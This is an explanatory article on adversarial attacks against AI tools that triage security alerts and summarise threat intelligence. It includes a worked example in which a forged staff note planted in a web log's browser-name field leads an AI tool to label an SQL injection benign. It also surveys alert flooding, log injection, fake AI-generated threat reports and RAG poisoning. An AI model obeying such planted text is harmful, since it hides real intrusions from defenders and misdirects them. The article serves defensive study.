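# Adversarial attacks on AI tools that triage security alerts and summarise threat intelligence

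## How an attacker's words reach an AI security tool

In an adversarial attack on an AI security tool, an attacker plants text or false evidence in the records the tool reads to try to change what it concludes about an intrusion. These tools sort security alerts and summarise incidents and threat reports. The newer ones use language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, and much of what they read comes from attackers.

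In the attacks described here, the alarm goes off and the AI tool reads the evidence but reaches the wrong conclusion. Two older tricks look similar but work differently. In evasion, the attacker changes the intrusion so that no alarm goes off. In alert flooding, the attacker sets off so many alarms that nobody reaches the real one in time.

### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Its role is to limit the damage from attacks that get past the preventive defences, according to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 NCSC post by David S, lists the usual staff: analysts who examine alerts, engineers who look after the tools, some managers, and sometimes people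 who study threats.

The analysts work from telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers record about their own activity. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers these records in one place and checks them against rules. When a record matches a rule, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be malicious. Someone then triages the alert by deciding whether it is real, how urgent it is and whether to pass it on. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so a real attack can continue if someone closes its alert by mistake.

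SOCs want AI help mainly because they receive too many alerts, most of them harmless. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts. Of these, 1,022 were unrelated to the recorded attack, and 433 of those showed only a successful login to a mail server. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise gets more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns of "alert fatigue", in which a team overwhelmed by false alarms misses the real event or reacts late.

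SOCs also read about attackers in *threat intelligence*, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as threat information that someone has gathered and interpreted to give context for decisions. Some of it arrives as bare indicators of compromise, traces such as a network address or a file fingerprint that suggest an attack. Much of the rest is ordinary writing, such as the *threat intelligence report*, which NIST defines as a prose document about attackers, their methods and their targets.

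An AI tool can use this material to produce a label for an event (such as "malicious" or "benign"), a free-text summary and a recommended action. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) treats these three outputs as separate targets for an attacker.

### One malicious request, from log line to decision

An attacker might send an online shop's search page a request whose web address contains a fragment of SQL, the language websites use to query their databases. If the shop's code passes the fragment along unchecked, the database will run it and may return the customer records. This technique, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old.

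The same request also contains a newer kind of attack. The attacker has replaced the short text that normally identifies the browser with a sentence posing as a note from the shop's security staff. In it, the attacker describes the traffic as an approved test and asks the reader to mark the entry as harmless.

The shop's web server records the request in one line. *Log Files*, part of the documentation for the Apache web server program, describes a common format in which the line holds the visitor's network address, a username if the visitor gave one, the time, the request, a status code, the size of the reply, the page the visitor claims to have come from, and the browser name. The server supplies the time, status code and size, but the browser name is only what the browser "reports about itself", so an attacker can falsify it. The documentation also warns that log files may contain text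 directly from the visitor that has not been made safe.

**The alert.** A few minutes later, a detection rule checks the log line. One real rule, Elastic's *Web Server Potential SQL Injection Request*, runs every ten minutes and compares web addresses with about sixty text patterns typical of database attacks. Every match produces an alert with the same name, "low" severity and a risk score of 21. One pattern matches any address in which "and" comes somewhere before "sleep", so a bedding shop could get false alerts all day from customers opening a page called "pillows-and-sleep-masks". The rule does not check the browser name, which contains the forged note, but an analyst or tool that opens the log line behind the alert will find it.

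The AI tool now receives the alert and the log line, and must label the alert malicious, suspicious or benign. The SQL fragment is strong evidence of an attack, but the forged note and a long history of harmless pillow alerts point towards benign. In this example, the tool labels the alert benign.

When the tool later summarises the day's alerts, it reduces this one to half a sentence about approved testing. A reader cannot tell from the summary that the word "approved" came from the visitor. Pandey and Bhujang recorded a similar result in a test, where a model described a log entry containing an obvious SQL injection as "routine application traffic".

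The tool recommends no action, and an analyst who has read only the paragraph agrees. If the label had been correct, the shop might have blocked the sender or taken the server off the network. Some organisations let software take such steps by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of automated response include quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking login credentials.

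The table marks who wrote each piece of text that reached the tool or came out of it.

| Text | Written by | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Attacker | Holds the SQL fragment |
| Browser name ("user agent") | Attacker | Holds the forged staff note |
| Referring page | Attacker | Any text the attacker likes |
| Attempted username | Attacker | Blank here; on a login page, whatever the visitor typed |
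| Domain name | Attacker | Enters a separate log if the attack makes the database look up a domain the attacker owns |
| Sender's network address | Shop's server, from the connection | May belong to a relay and not to the attacker's own machine |
| Time, status code, reply size | Shop's server | Give hints about whether the attack worked |
| Alert name, severity, risk score | Author of the rule | Identical for every match |
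| Label, summary, recommendation | AI tool | Built from everything above |

Pandey and Bhujang also count the request body and the raw, unparsed log message as attacker-written. An attacker has some influence over the defender's own fields as well, such as the status code, which depends on the request, but a three-digit code is too short to hold a sentence.

This route is attractive because it requires little of the attacker. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker with no password, no access to the internal network and no ability to alter the logs afterwards. The defender's own logging carries the attacker's words to the model, so the attacker only has to guess that a language model reads the logs at some later stage.

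### Why a model can take evidence for an instruction

A person who finds the forged note in a browser-name field can see at once that it is in the wrong place, but a language model has a harder time because it receives its instructions and the evidence in the same text. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, software lists the names and values of the log's fields and sends them to the model with its instructions as one continuous text, the prompt. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next.

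In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that nothing inside a language model separates instructions from untrusted text. By contrast, SQL injection can be prevented because a programmer can send the database its command and the visitor's input separately, and the database will then never run the input as a command. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator, or put markers around untrusted text, and these measures help. But in David C's view they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and a complete fix may never come. Although this is only a forecast, a team already cannot treat the problem as a bug that the next update will remove.

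This technique is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants text in data that a language model will later read, and words it so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the AI tool directly. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

Planted evidence can mislead an AI tool without containing an instruction. Our attacker could have filled the browser-name field with the name of a security scanner that the shop uses. This false clue might fool a human analyst just as well, and teaching a model to ignore instructions in its data would not prevent this.

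Full logs are far too long to show the model, so many SOC tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first fetches the documents most relevant to a question and the model then answers from them. A planted line can affect the answer only if the software fetches it. The attacker has an advantage here because analysts ask about attacks, and traces of an attack look relevant to such questions. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* makes this point. It describes an experiment on a RAG tool that summarises logs, with instructions hidden in the same browser-name field as in the bedding shop example.

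The project calls its planted entries "poisoned" logs. Poisoning means planting false material in the data or documents that a system learns from or uses to answer questions. The term covers both corrupting a training set, which changes the model itself, and adding a fake report to a RAG database, which changes only the answers that draw on that report. Planting a log entry that contains a hidden command is both poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

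How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the tool can do besides write text. Pandey and Bhujang studied a tool that only gives advice and cannot run commands, delete evidence or change anything in the SIEM. An attacker who manipulates it puts a wrong opinion in front of a person, who may or may not act on it. An agent is a language model that has access to other software and chooses its own next step. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested receive one alert and decide what to search for in the SIEM. Other agents can change systems. David C advises designers to assume that whoever manipulates such a model can do anything its connected tools can do.

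### What the attacker wants

The attacker's obvious aim is to hide an attack, as in the bedding shop example. A summary that omits the event or describes it mildly can delay a response, even if the tool never calls the event harmless.

An attacker may also want to fake an attack. Text that imitates a serious break-in can lead defenders to investigate something that never happened, or to cause damage themselves by blocking an innocent customer or shutting down a working server.

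Misdirecting the investigation is subtler, because the tool reports a real incident but gets an important detail wrong, such as the machine involved or the person to contact. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's experiment, the planted text was meant to add an instruction to the summary for analysts to report the incident to the attacker's email address. An analyst who complied would have told the attacker what the defenders knew.

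Finally, the attacker may want to keep the tool from reaching any conclusion, for instance with text that makes the model refuse the task. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, lists "denial of analysis" alongside suppressed detections and decoy investigations. It also lists tool calls directed by the attacker, which can serve any of these aims, and others, when the target is an agent.

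### How widely SOCs use these tools in 2026

Most SOCs use AI of some kind, but surveys differ in which uses they count. The broadest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), where 77% of organisations said they had adopted AI for cybersecurity. The most common purpose was detecting phishing (52%), which doesn't require a language model, so the 77% figure is a poor estimate of how many organisations use AI for triage.

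The training institute SANS (2026) surveyed 444 people, mostly from security teams, and found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, a figure that includes older statistical detectors as well as language models. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that only 36% have made the tools part of a defined workflow, while 43% use them outside one. Crowley describes analysts who pick up AI tools individually, often with no rules about how to check the output. If an analyst pastes a suspicious log line into a chatbot, the attacker's text reaches the model without passing through any safeguards in the SOC's official tools. Among respondents, 38% use vendors' products unchanged, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own.

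There is less evidence on what analysts ask. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, an older model, over ten months. The largest share of queries, 31%, asked what a command does, and another 22% concerned writing and editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI agent its researchers built and deployed in a working SOC, cites the same field study as finding that analysts kept the decisions to themselves. That is somewhat reassuring, but to explain a command the model often has to read text that an intruder typed, and an analyst who asks for an explanation will presumably rely on the answer.

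Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. An attacker can distort the summaries they trust without producing a wrong label. The interviewers had not listed prompt injection or poisoning among the risks to discuss, but participants kept raising them. Participants still wanted to adopt the tools, and said competitive pressure left them little choice.

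## Evasion, alert flooding and forged logs, 1998 to 2020

Researchers began studying how to mislead security tools long before those tools used language models. They first studied the network intrusion detection system (IDS), which receives copies of a network's traffic and raises an alert when something in it looks like an attack. Most of these systems relied on signatures, fixed strings of characters that a known attack always contains.

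### Attacks that raise no alert

Network traffic travels in small units called packets, and two computers may treat an unusual packet differently. An IDS that monitors only the traffic can therefore wrongly predict how the target computer will process it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed how an attacker can exploit such errors. In what they called evasion, the target accepts a packet that the IDS discards, so the IDS misses part of the attack. In insertion, the IDS accepts a packet that the target never processes, and the extra characters break up the attack string so that it no longer matches the signature.

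The test case was an attack on a web program called phf, which an IDS could recognise by those three letters in the request. An attacker can insert extra letters between them, using packets that expire after passing the IDS but before reaching the web server. The server then receives "phf", while the IDS reads a longer, meaningless word that doesn't match its signature.

Ptacek and Newsham tried many deformed versions of this attack on four popular products. None of the four recognised it in any of the fragmentation tests, in which the attacker splits packets into smaller pieces and the target reassembles them. SessionWall-3, the strictest product, did correctly ignore the invalid packets in all three insertion tests. Many of the flaws were ordinary bugs that a vendor could fix, but others were harder to fix because operating systems reassemble overlapping pieces differently, and an IDS cannot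 determine from a packet which system the target runs.

An AI triage tool that starts work only when an alert exists can't help if an attack evades the intrusion detection system (IDS) and raises no alert. The target's own logs may still contain traces of the attack, and the evasion itself can look suspicious. Ptacek and Newsham considered a connection made up entirely of overlapping pieces almost certainly an attack, even if the IDS could not identify which one.

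### Alarms set off on purpose

The free IDS Snort has public rules, so an attacker can look up exactly what triggers each alert. In March 2001, Klemencic (2001) passed on the announcement of a tool called Stick in *Re: Statefull inspection on IDS - Stick*. Stick converts Snort's rules into a program that produces packets to match them. A similar tool, Snot, appeared around the same time.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) reported in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* that Stick could imitate 450 attacks from random addresses within two seconds. Stick's author, Giovanni, described the target in *Fun with Packets* as "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Posting as Cortez (2001) in *Re: Stick DOS*, Giovanni also reported that a commercial IDS, RealSecure 5.5, had switched itself off with an error during testing.

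Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise a flood like this and find a countermeasure. They worried more about quieter uses of false alarms, which they named "squealing" after Snort's pig logo. They built a tool, which they never released, and used it to trigger almost every rule in the Snort files they tested. An attacker with such a tool could hide a real attack among false ones, or make one organisation appear to be attacking another. Enough false alarms could also discredit everything the IDS had recorded, and false data could distort what a statistical detector learns to treat as normal.

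Patton and colleagues called the form closest to manipulated triage "target conditioning". The attacker repeatedly sets off one alarm with harmless activity until the administrator investigates it and marks it as a false positive. Then the attacker uses the same activity in a real attack. The alarm still goes off and the record is intact, but the administrator has learned to ignore the alarm. The pillow alerts in the bedding shop example had this effect by accident. The researchers demonstrated only the false alarms, on one version of Snort, and did not test how administrators would react.

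Their main proposal was to make the IDS keep track of connections. Most internet connections open with a three-message handshake, but a lone forged packet has no handshake before it. An IDS that checks for one can ignore the simplest forgeries. However, some traffic has no handshake, and an attacker who opens a real connection can still send text that matches a rule.

False alarms do more damage when software responds to them automatically. Ptacek and Newsham had already warned that an attacker could forge an attack that appears to come from an organisation's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses. An IDS that blocks every apparent attacker would then cut the organisation off from those servers. They advised never responding automatically to an attack that is easy to forge, and this advice also applies to AI agents that manage computer systems based on telemetry.

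### Forged and broken log entries

Classical log injection exploits the format of the log. Many logs are plain text with one event per line, so a line break marks the end of an entry. If a program copies a visitor's input into the log unchanged, an attacker can include a line break in the input to end the genuine entry early, then write a false one below it. The false entry might record an employee login that never happened.

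An attacker can also corrupt an existing log entry without adding a new one. A stray quotation mark or separator may push values into the wrong fields or make the line unreadable to the SIEM. If no rule can then check the line, the attacker evades detection.

Log injection also lets the attacker fake the fields that the server normally fills in, such as the time and the status code. Changing an entry after the server has stored it is a different attack and usually requires access to the storage. Ptacek and Newsham mentioned such tampering as a danger of badly built systems, since it destroys the record's value as evidence.

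Programmers can prevent log injection by replacing each line break in the input with a harmless visible code, or by using a format that keeps the fields strictly separate. This works because software can easily distinguish a line break from a letter, but it doesn't stop the forged staff note, which consists of ordinary letters.

### Noise that misled a learning system

By the mid-2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) were spreading faster than people could write signatures for them. Researchers responded with software that wrote signatures automatically. One such system, Polygraph, collected suspicious traffic and looked for text that many of the samples shared. It could write signatures even for worms that changed most of their content with each copy, because a few characters needed for the break-in had to stay the same.

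*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm designed to defeat signature generators. With each real copy of itself, the worm sends the same target a harmless decoy. The decoy shares some random characters with the real copy but lacks the essential ones. Because the two messages have the same sender and destination, both end up among the suspicious samples.

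Polygraph then groups the samples by repeatedly merging the pair whose shared text is least likely to occur in innocent traffic. If every character has the same chance *p* of matching by accident, *n* shared characters match with probability *p*ⁿ, so longer shared text looks more distinctive. In the experiments, each decoy shared ten random characters with its worm, while all the worms shared only two characters beyond the standard wording of a web request. Polygraph therefore tended to pair each worm with its decoy and write a signature for random characters that would not appear in the next copy.

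Another of Polygraph's three signature types required a different trick. It gives each piece of text a score:

score = log [ P(text appears in suspicious traffic) ÷ P(text appears in innocent traffic) ]

The detector adds up the scores of all the pieces found in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Perdisci and colleagues filled their decoys with overlapping fragments of phrases from ordinary web requests, such as the name of a Firefox version. An innocent request with the full phrase contains every fragment, so all their scores count and its total can be higher than the worm's. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent requests.

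Polygraph's designers had reported that it worked even when 80% of the suspicious samples were noise. With one decoy per worm, or 50% noise, the attack usually spoiled any single type of signature, but it spoiled all three types at once in only 44.4% of 45 runs with one pair of phrases and 20% of 20 runs with another. Two decoys per worm raised these figures to 62.2% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues' emphasis on the 50% figure therefore makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it was, although two decoys still produce less noise than the reported 80% limit. They had to rebuild Polygraph from its published description because the original software was not public.

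The designers had tested their system against accidental noise, so they learned little about how it would handle noise meant to mislead it. Similarly, a triage tool's accuracy on ordinary alerts is a poor guide to how it will handle alerts meant to deceive it.

### Choosing alerts when an attacker knows the policy

Two 2017 papers treat the choice of which alerts to examine as a game between a defender and an attacker. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) covers both outside attackers and insiders who misuse sensitive data. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) takes its scenario from a US Air Force unit that receives millions of alerts a day and still has thousands left after automatic screening.

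In Schlenker and colleagues' model, the defender first chooses how to divide the alerts among analysts, and may do so partly at random. The attacker knows this policy and picks a target system and an attack method. Each method sets off alerts of different severity with known probabilities. A flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, for instance, might cause a high-severity alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% and a low one 5%.

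Alerts of the same severity from the same system form a category, and the defender cannot tell them apart without examining them. The chance of detecting an attack whose alert falls into a given category is

*x* = (*E*₁*n*₁ + *E*₂*n*₂ + …) ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of alerts in the category, *n*₁ is the average number that the first analyst examines, and *E*₁ is that analyst's effectiveness against the attacker's method. The attacker picks the system and method with the highest expected damage. The defender looks for the policy that makes this worst case as mild as possible.

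Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best average workload for each analyst, but that workload may be impossible to schedule. An analyst who needs 0.4 of a shift per alert can finish only two in a shift, so no rota can produce an average of 2.5. Schlenker and colleagues proved that finding the true optimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. Their method sets a whole-number limit on how many alerts of each type an analyst takes and searches for the best combination of limits. A shortcut that tries only limits close to the ideal averages was up to 100 times faster and lost less than 1% in quality.

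They compared this method with two simpler policies in randomly generated games, where the defender lost between 1 and 10 points for an undetected attack and nothing for a detected one. With four alert types, a defender using the method lost 7.52 points on average, compared with 9.09 for one who always took the most serious alerts from the most important systems and 9.65 for one who assigned alerts at random. A defender therefore needs more than unpredictability, because a random policy wastes effort on systems where little is at stake.

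*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extends the game to many rounds. In each round, the defender has a budget for examining alerts and the attacker has one for launching attacks. The attacker knows the defender's policy, the backlog and every past decision. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is the defender's random choices for the current round. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a less informed attacker can do no better.

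An attack may set off several alerts, and the defender catches it by examining any one of them. Suppose there are *N* alerts of one type, *S* of them come from the attack, and the defender examines *k* at random. The chance of missing the attack is

C(*N* − *S*, *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of possible selections that contain none of the attack's alerts. If the attack sets off alerts of several types, the model multiplies the chances for each type.

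There are far too many possible policies to compare them all, so Tong and colleagues built a solution in steps. They gave each side a simple policy and solved that small game. They then trained one neural network to find the attacker's best reply to the defender's current mix of policies, and another to find the defender's best reply to the attacker's. They added both replies to the game, solved it again and repeated the process until neither side could improve much. The process is not guaranteed to end, but in their experiments it took fewer than 15 repetitions.

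They tested the resulting policy with Suricata, another free IDS, on recorded traffic from a small network. To imitate a larger organisation, they multiplied the false alarms by 100, to about 91,800 every half-hour. In one set of tests the defender could examine 1,000 of them. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing the checks equally among the alert types, and misjudging the attacker's budget made it only about 5% worse. Its lead was less consistent in a second test, on credit card fraud. An older game-theoretic method beat it there by 8% to 13% against an attacker who chose the most damaging frauds first.

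### Why a predictable ranking fails

Following Suricata's own priorities produced the worst results in Tong and colleagues' intrusion test, and the reason can be inferred from their published figures. Suricata gives top priority to two of the seven alert types in the experiment. Harmless activity set off about 48,100 alerts of these two types every half-hour, so a defender who works down the ranking uses all 1,000 checks on them and never reaches the other five types.

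Four of the seven attacks, including password guessing and an attack on a website, set off none of the top-priority alerts. An attacker who knows the ranking can choose any of these four and be sure that nobody will check the alerts it sets off. The website attack sets off six alerts of a type that also produces about 1,600 false ones. If the defender divided the checks equally instead, about 143 would go to that type, and the chance of catching the attack would be 43% by the formula above.

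In this case the attacker has picked an attack whose alerts nobody reads. The alerts are accurate, and the attacker has not hidden anything, flooded anyone or planted any text. The bedding shop's low-severity alert could also go unread if the SOC always starts with the highest scores and runs out of time. The attacker would then not need the forged note. An AI tool that ranks alerts consistently creates the same opportunity for anyone who can get a copy and test it.

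### The three attacks compared

Tong and colleagues assumed that a defender who examines an alert always recognises the attack. Manipulated triage breaks exactly this assumption. Schlenker and colleagues' formula does have a place for it, because flooding increases *N*, the number of alerts, while a misleading note reduces *E*, the effectiveness of whoever examines them. With evasion added, the chance that an attack leads to a response is

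P(an alert goes off) × P(someone examines it) × P(the examiner escalates it)

and each kind of attack reduces a different factor. (Research on fake threat reports uses "evasion" and "flooding" in other senses.)

| | Evasion | Alert flooding | Manipulated triage or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | The detector raises no alert | Nobody examines the real alert in time | Someone, or an AI tool, examines the alert and reaches the wrong conclusion |
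| What record remains | Possibly nothing in the detector, though the target's own logs may hold traces | The real alert, unread among the false ones | The alert, the evidence, the planted text and a written verdict that is wrong |
| How visible the attack is | Low, unless someone notices the odd traffic | High, because the number of alerts jumps, although the real one stays hidden | Low, because the number of alerts is normal and this one looks settled |
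| Which defence helps | Better-tested detectors, and a second source of information about the target | Checks for real connections, grouping of repeated alerts, and a policy the attacker cannot predict | A record of who wrote each piece of text, and a check against evidence the attacker could not write |

An example with invented numbers shows how the last two factors interact. A SOC receives 1,000 alerts, one of them real, and has time to examine 100 picked at random, so it has a 10% chance of examining the real one. If the attacker floods the SOC until it has 10,000 alerts, the chance falls to 1%.

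Now suppose that an analyst who examines the real alert escalates it 90% of the time, and that convincing planted text reduces this to 10%. The planted text does not change the number of alerts.

| Attack | Chance of examining the real alert | Chance of escalating it once examined | Overall chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Flooding | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
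| Manipulation | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Both | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Here, one sentence of manipulation does about as much damage as a flood of 9,000 false alerts, which everyone will notice.

If the SOC buys an AI tool that can examine every alert with the same 90% accuracy, the overall chance of escalation rises from 9% to 90%, and a flood makes no difference as long as the tool keeps up. Planted text still cuts the chance to 10%. The SOC is better off than before in every case, but attackers now have much more to gain from misleading the tool than from flooding it.

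Attackers can also use one technique to prepare for another. A flood of alerts may push tired analysts to rely on the AI tool's summary, and every decoy can carry the same note about an approved test, so that the claim seems well supported. Conditioning also works well with a note, because a tool that consults past decisions will find many similar alerts that analysts closed as harmless. An attacker might use evasion to hide the theft itself and leave one obvious alert elsewhere, with planted text that sends investigators to the wrong machine. If the shop's server is open to log injection, the attacker can also forge evidence for the note, such as an entry showing that the security staff's scanner logged in a minute earlier.

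## Fake and poisoned threat reports, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can also mislead a security team by publishing false text where threat intelligence software will probably collect it, without breaking into a database or sending anything to the team's computers. Much threat intelligence comes from blogs, forums and social media, where anyone can post, and software collects and processes these posts automatically. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on RAG systems, calls this method "passive poisoning".

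### Scoring the credibility of a post

*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes three kinds of lie that could reach defenders this way. The simplest is an invented flaw, for example in the Firefox browser, which leads people to try to fix something that isn't broken. The second misdescribes a real flaw. If the database program MySQL is open to SQL injection, a post reporting some other weakness in MySQL draws attention away from the real one. The third, "negative" intelligence, denies that a real flaw exists.

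News of a security flaw often appears in open sources before it reaches the official databases, so ignoring those sources would mean learning of some flaws later. Khurana and colleagues therefore tried to score individual posts for credibility. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and asked graduate students to label a sample of 2,000 as credible or not. The students agreed well enough on 1,206 of them, including 253 that they judged non-credible.

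The software converted each post's security vocabulary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar vocabulary lay close together. It then measured the distance from a new post to the centre of the credible group (*d*₁) and to the centre of the non-credible group (*d*₂):

score = 1 − *d*₁ ÷ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

One post announcing a working attack on an add-on for the Joomla website software lay 0.007 from the credible centre and 0.026 from the other, for a score of 0.79. A second classifier used the post's length and age, the reputation of any website it linked to, and its writer's standing on Reddit. Together, the two methods classified about 72% of posts correctly on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, where guessing would get 50%.

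That is too weak for a filter used on its own. The score measures how closely a post resembles credible posts and doesn't check the post's claim. An attacker who plans ahead can build up an old account with good standing and link to a reputable site. The method also favoured older posts, although the main reason to read Reddit is to hear about flaws early. Later defences had the same problem.

### Fakes that fooled professionals

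Writing convincing fake threat reports used to take some expertise. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 to write them. GPT-2 was an early language model that produced fluent text but was not specialised in security, so they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 1,000 news articles from Krebs on Security, 16,000 records of known flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. The model could then continue an opening phrase as a plausible report. Given a genuine opening about the group APT41, for example, it wrote that the group was in Moscow, although security researchers usually trace it to China.

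The researchers mixed fake and genuine samples and showed them to security professionals, including threat hunters, who look for attacks that alarms have missed. The CyberWire's *Misinformation risk and the security community*, a first-person account of the study, says they had between five and thirty years of experience. The professionals were as likely to believe the fake samples as the genuine ones, and they believed most of both. One fake described attacks on airlines' flight data, and The Conversation's *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts* warns that such a report could keep analysts from dealing with real flaws. However, it is easier to misjudge a passage than a source, and a hunter at work can also check who published a report.

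Software that extracts facts from reports may drop this context. Ranade and colleagues fed their fakes to a system that builds a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things, such as a hacking group and the malware it uses. The graph then returned wrong answers to queries. One fake began with a genuine headline about the SolarWinds break-in of 2020, in which attackers reached many organisations through one company's network-monitoring software. GPT-2 added that the attackers had used a flaw in a Windows component. Once the software has turned this sentence into a link between "SolarWinds" and the Windows flaw, an analyst who queries the graph sees the link but not the text that might have aroused suspicion.

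Huang and colleagues tested people again in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), with fakes from a newer fine-tuned model. Annotators with and without a computer science background could not tell the fake reports from genuine ones. The researchers published their collection for testing automatic detectors, because no public collection of fake threat intelligence existed. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) produced fakes with TinyLlama, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the attack now costs almost nothing.

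Detectors that look for machine-written prose don't test whether a report is false. Most of the practitioners whom Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed already valued language models for writing reports, so plenty of genuine reports now look machine-written too. A person can also write a false report without a language model.

### Irrelevant text that passes as a threat

A fake report does the most damage if it gets through several stages of processing. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) combines the designs of earlier systems into one five-stage pipeline and studies three attacks on it.

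| Stage | What happens there | Attack studied |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Software gathers social media posts, blogs, vendors' reports and records of flaws | The attacker publishes fakes for it to collect |
| AI-based analysis | A classifier keeps the security-related texts, and other models extract details | "Evasion" |
| Monitoring and validation | The texts appear on a dashboard, where analysts confirm or reject them | "Flooding" |
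| Threat scoring | The system rates how severe and urgent each threat is | None |
| Actionability | The team searches the results and acts on them, and confirmed texts go back to retrain the classifier | "Poisoning" |

"Evasion" here means that the attacker makes text unrelated to security look like a threat, so that the classifier keeps it. This is almost the reverse of the older kind of evasion, in which an attack raises no alarm. "Flooding" means filling the dashboard with such texts and reworded copies of genuine reports. "Poisoning" means that the accepted fakes end up in the classifier's training data.

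To make the fakes, Shafee and colleagues started with 11,074 security-related tweets. A small neural network picked out the three words in each tweet that mattered most for recognising it as a security message. ChatGPT-4o then kept those words and rewrote the text around them to remove the security content. In an example from the paper, a tweet about a "remote code execution" flaw, one of the most serious kinds, becomes an announcement of a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module. The abbreviation, RCE, stays the same, and the severity score of 10 out of 10 becomes a performance rating.

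The researchers revised their instructions to ChatGPT five times, testing each version against the specialised classifier they meant to fool. Three analysts then removed 1,340 fakes that did not look like security messages, which left 9,734 fakes. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of these irrelevant texts that each model classified as security-related. The last two columns come from a second collection, AnnoCTR, which contains passages from longer threat reports.

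| Model | Tweets, first instructions | Tweets, final instructions | Report passages | Longer passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

The 97% leaves out the fakes that the analysts had already discarded. The classifier accepted 9,402 texts, which is 85% of all that ChatGPT wrote. An attacker who can't pay three analysts to check the output should expect a rate nearer 85%, which is still very high. More oddly, ChatGPT-4o accepted three quarters of the texts that it had itself written to contain no security information. Apparently both kinds of model classified the messages largely by their vocabulary and format.

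For the flooding test, the researchers produced 110,740 paraphrases of genuine tweets and 23,547 versions with swapped details, such as another product name. The classifier accepted 88% of the paraphrases and 82% of the altered versions. This shows that a flood would reach analysts, but nobody measured how they coped with a full dashboard, so it is unclear how much harm it would do.

In the poisoning test, the researchers labelled the 9,402 accepted fakes as genuine security messages and added them to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of real security messages that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its finds that are real). The score fell slowly at first, from 0.93 after 500 fakes to 0.90 after 4,500. By the last round it was 0.57, and the classifier missed about half the genuine messages.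 Nearly half of the training texts labelled as security-related were fakes by then.

This assumes that analysts on duty would confirm thousands of fakes. The three analysts in the study knew that every text was fake and only had to say whether it resembled a security message. A working analyst acting on a message about a "configuration expansion module" would probably notice that it doesn't describe a threat. The retraining result is best read as a warning about what happens if nobody checks the texts.

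### Five changed words in a reference text

RAG systems can use new documents without retraining, so a false document can affect their answers as soon as the software retrieves it. For an attack called PoisonedRAG to succeed, the planted text must be similar enough to the question for the software to retrieve it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) cites a 90% success rate for PoisonedRAG with five planted texts among millions.

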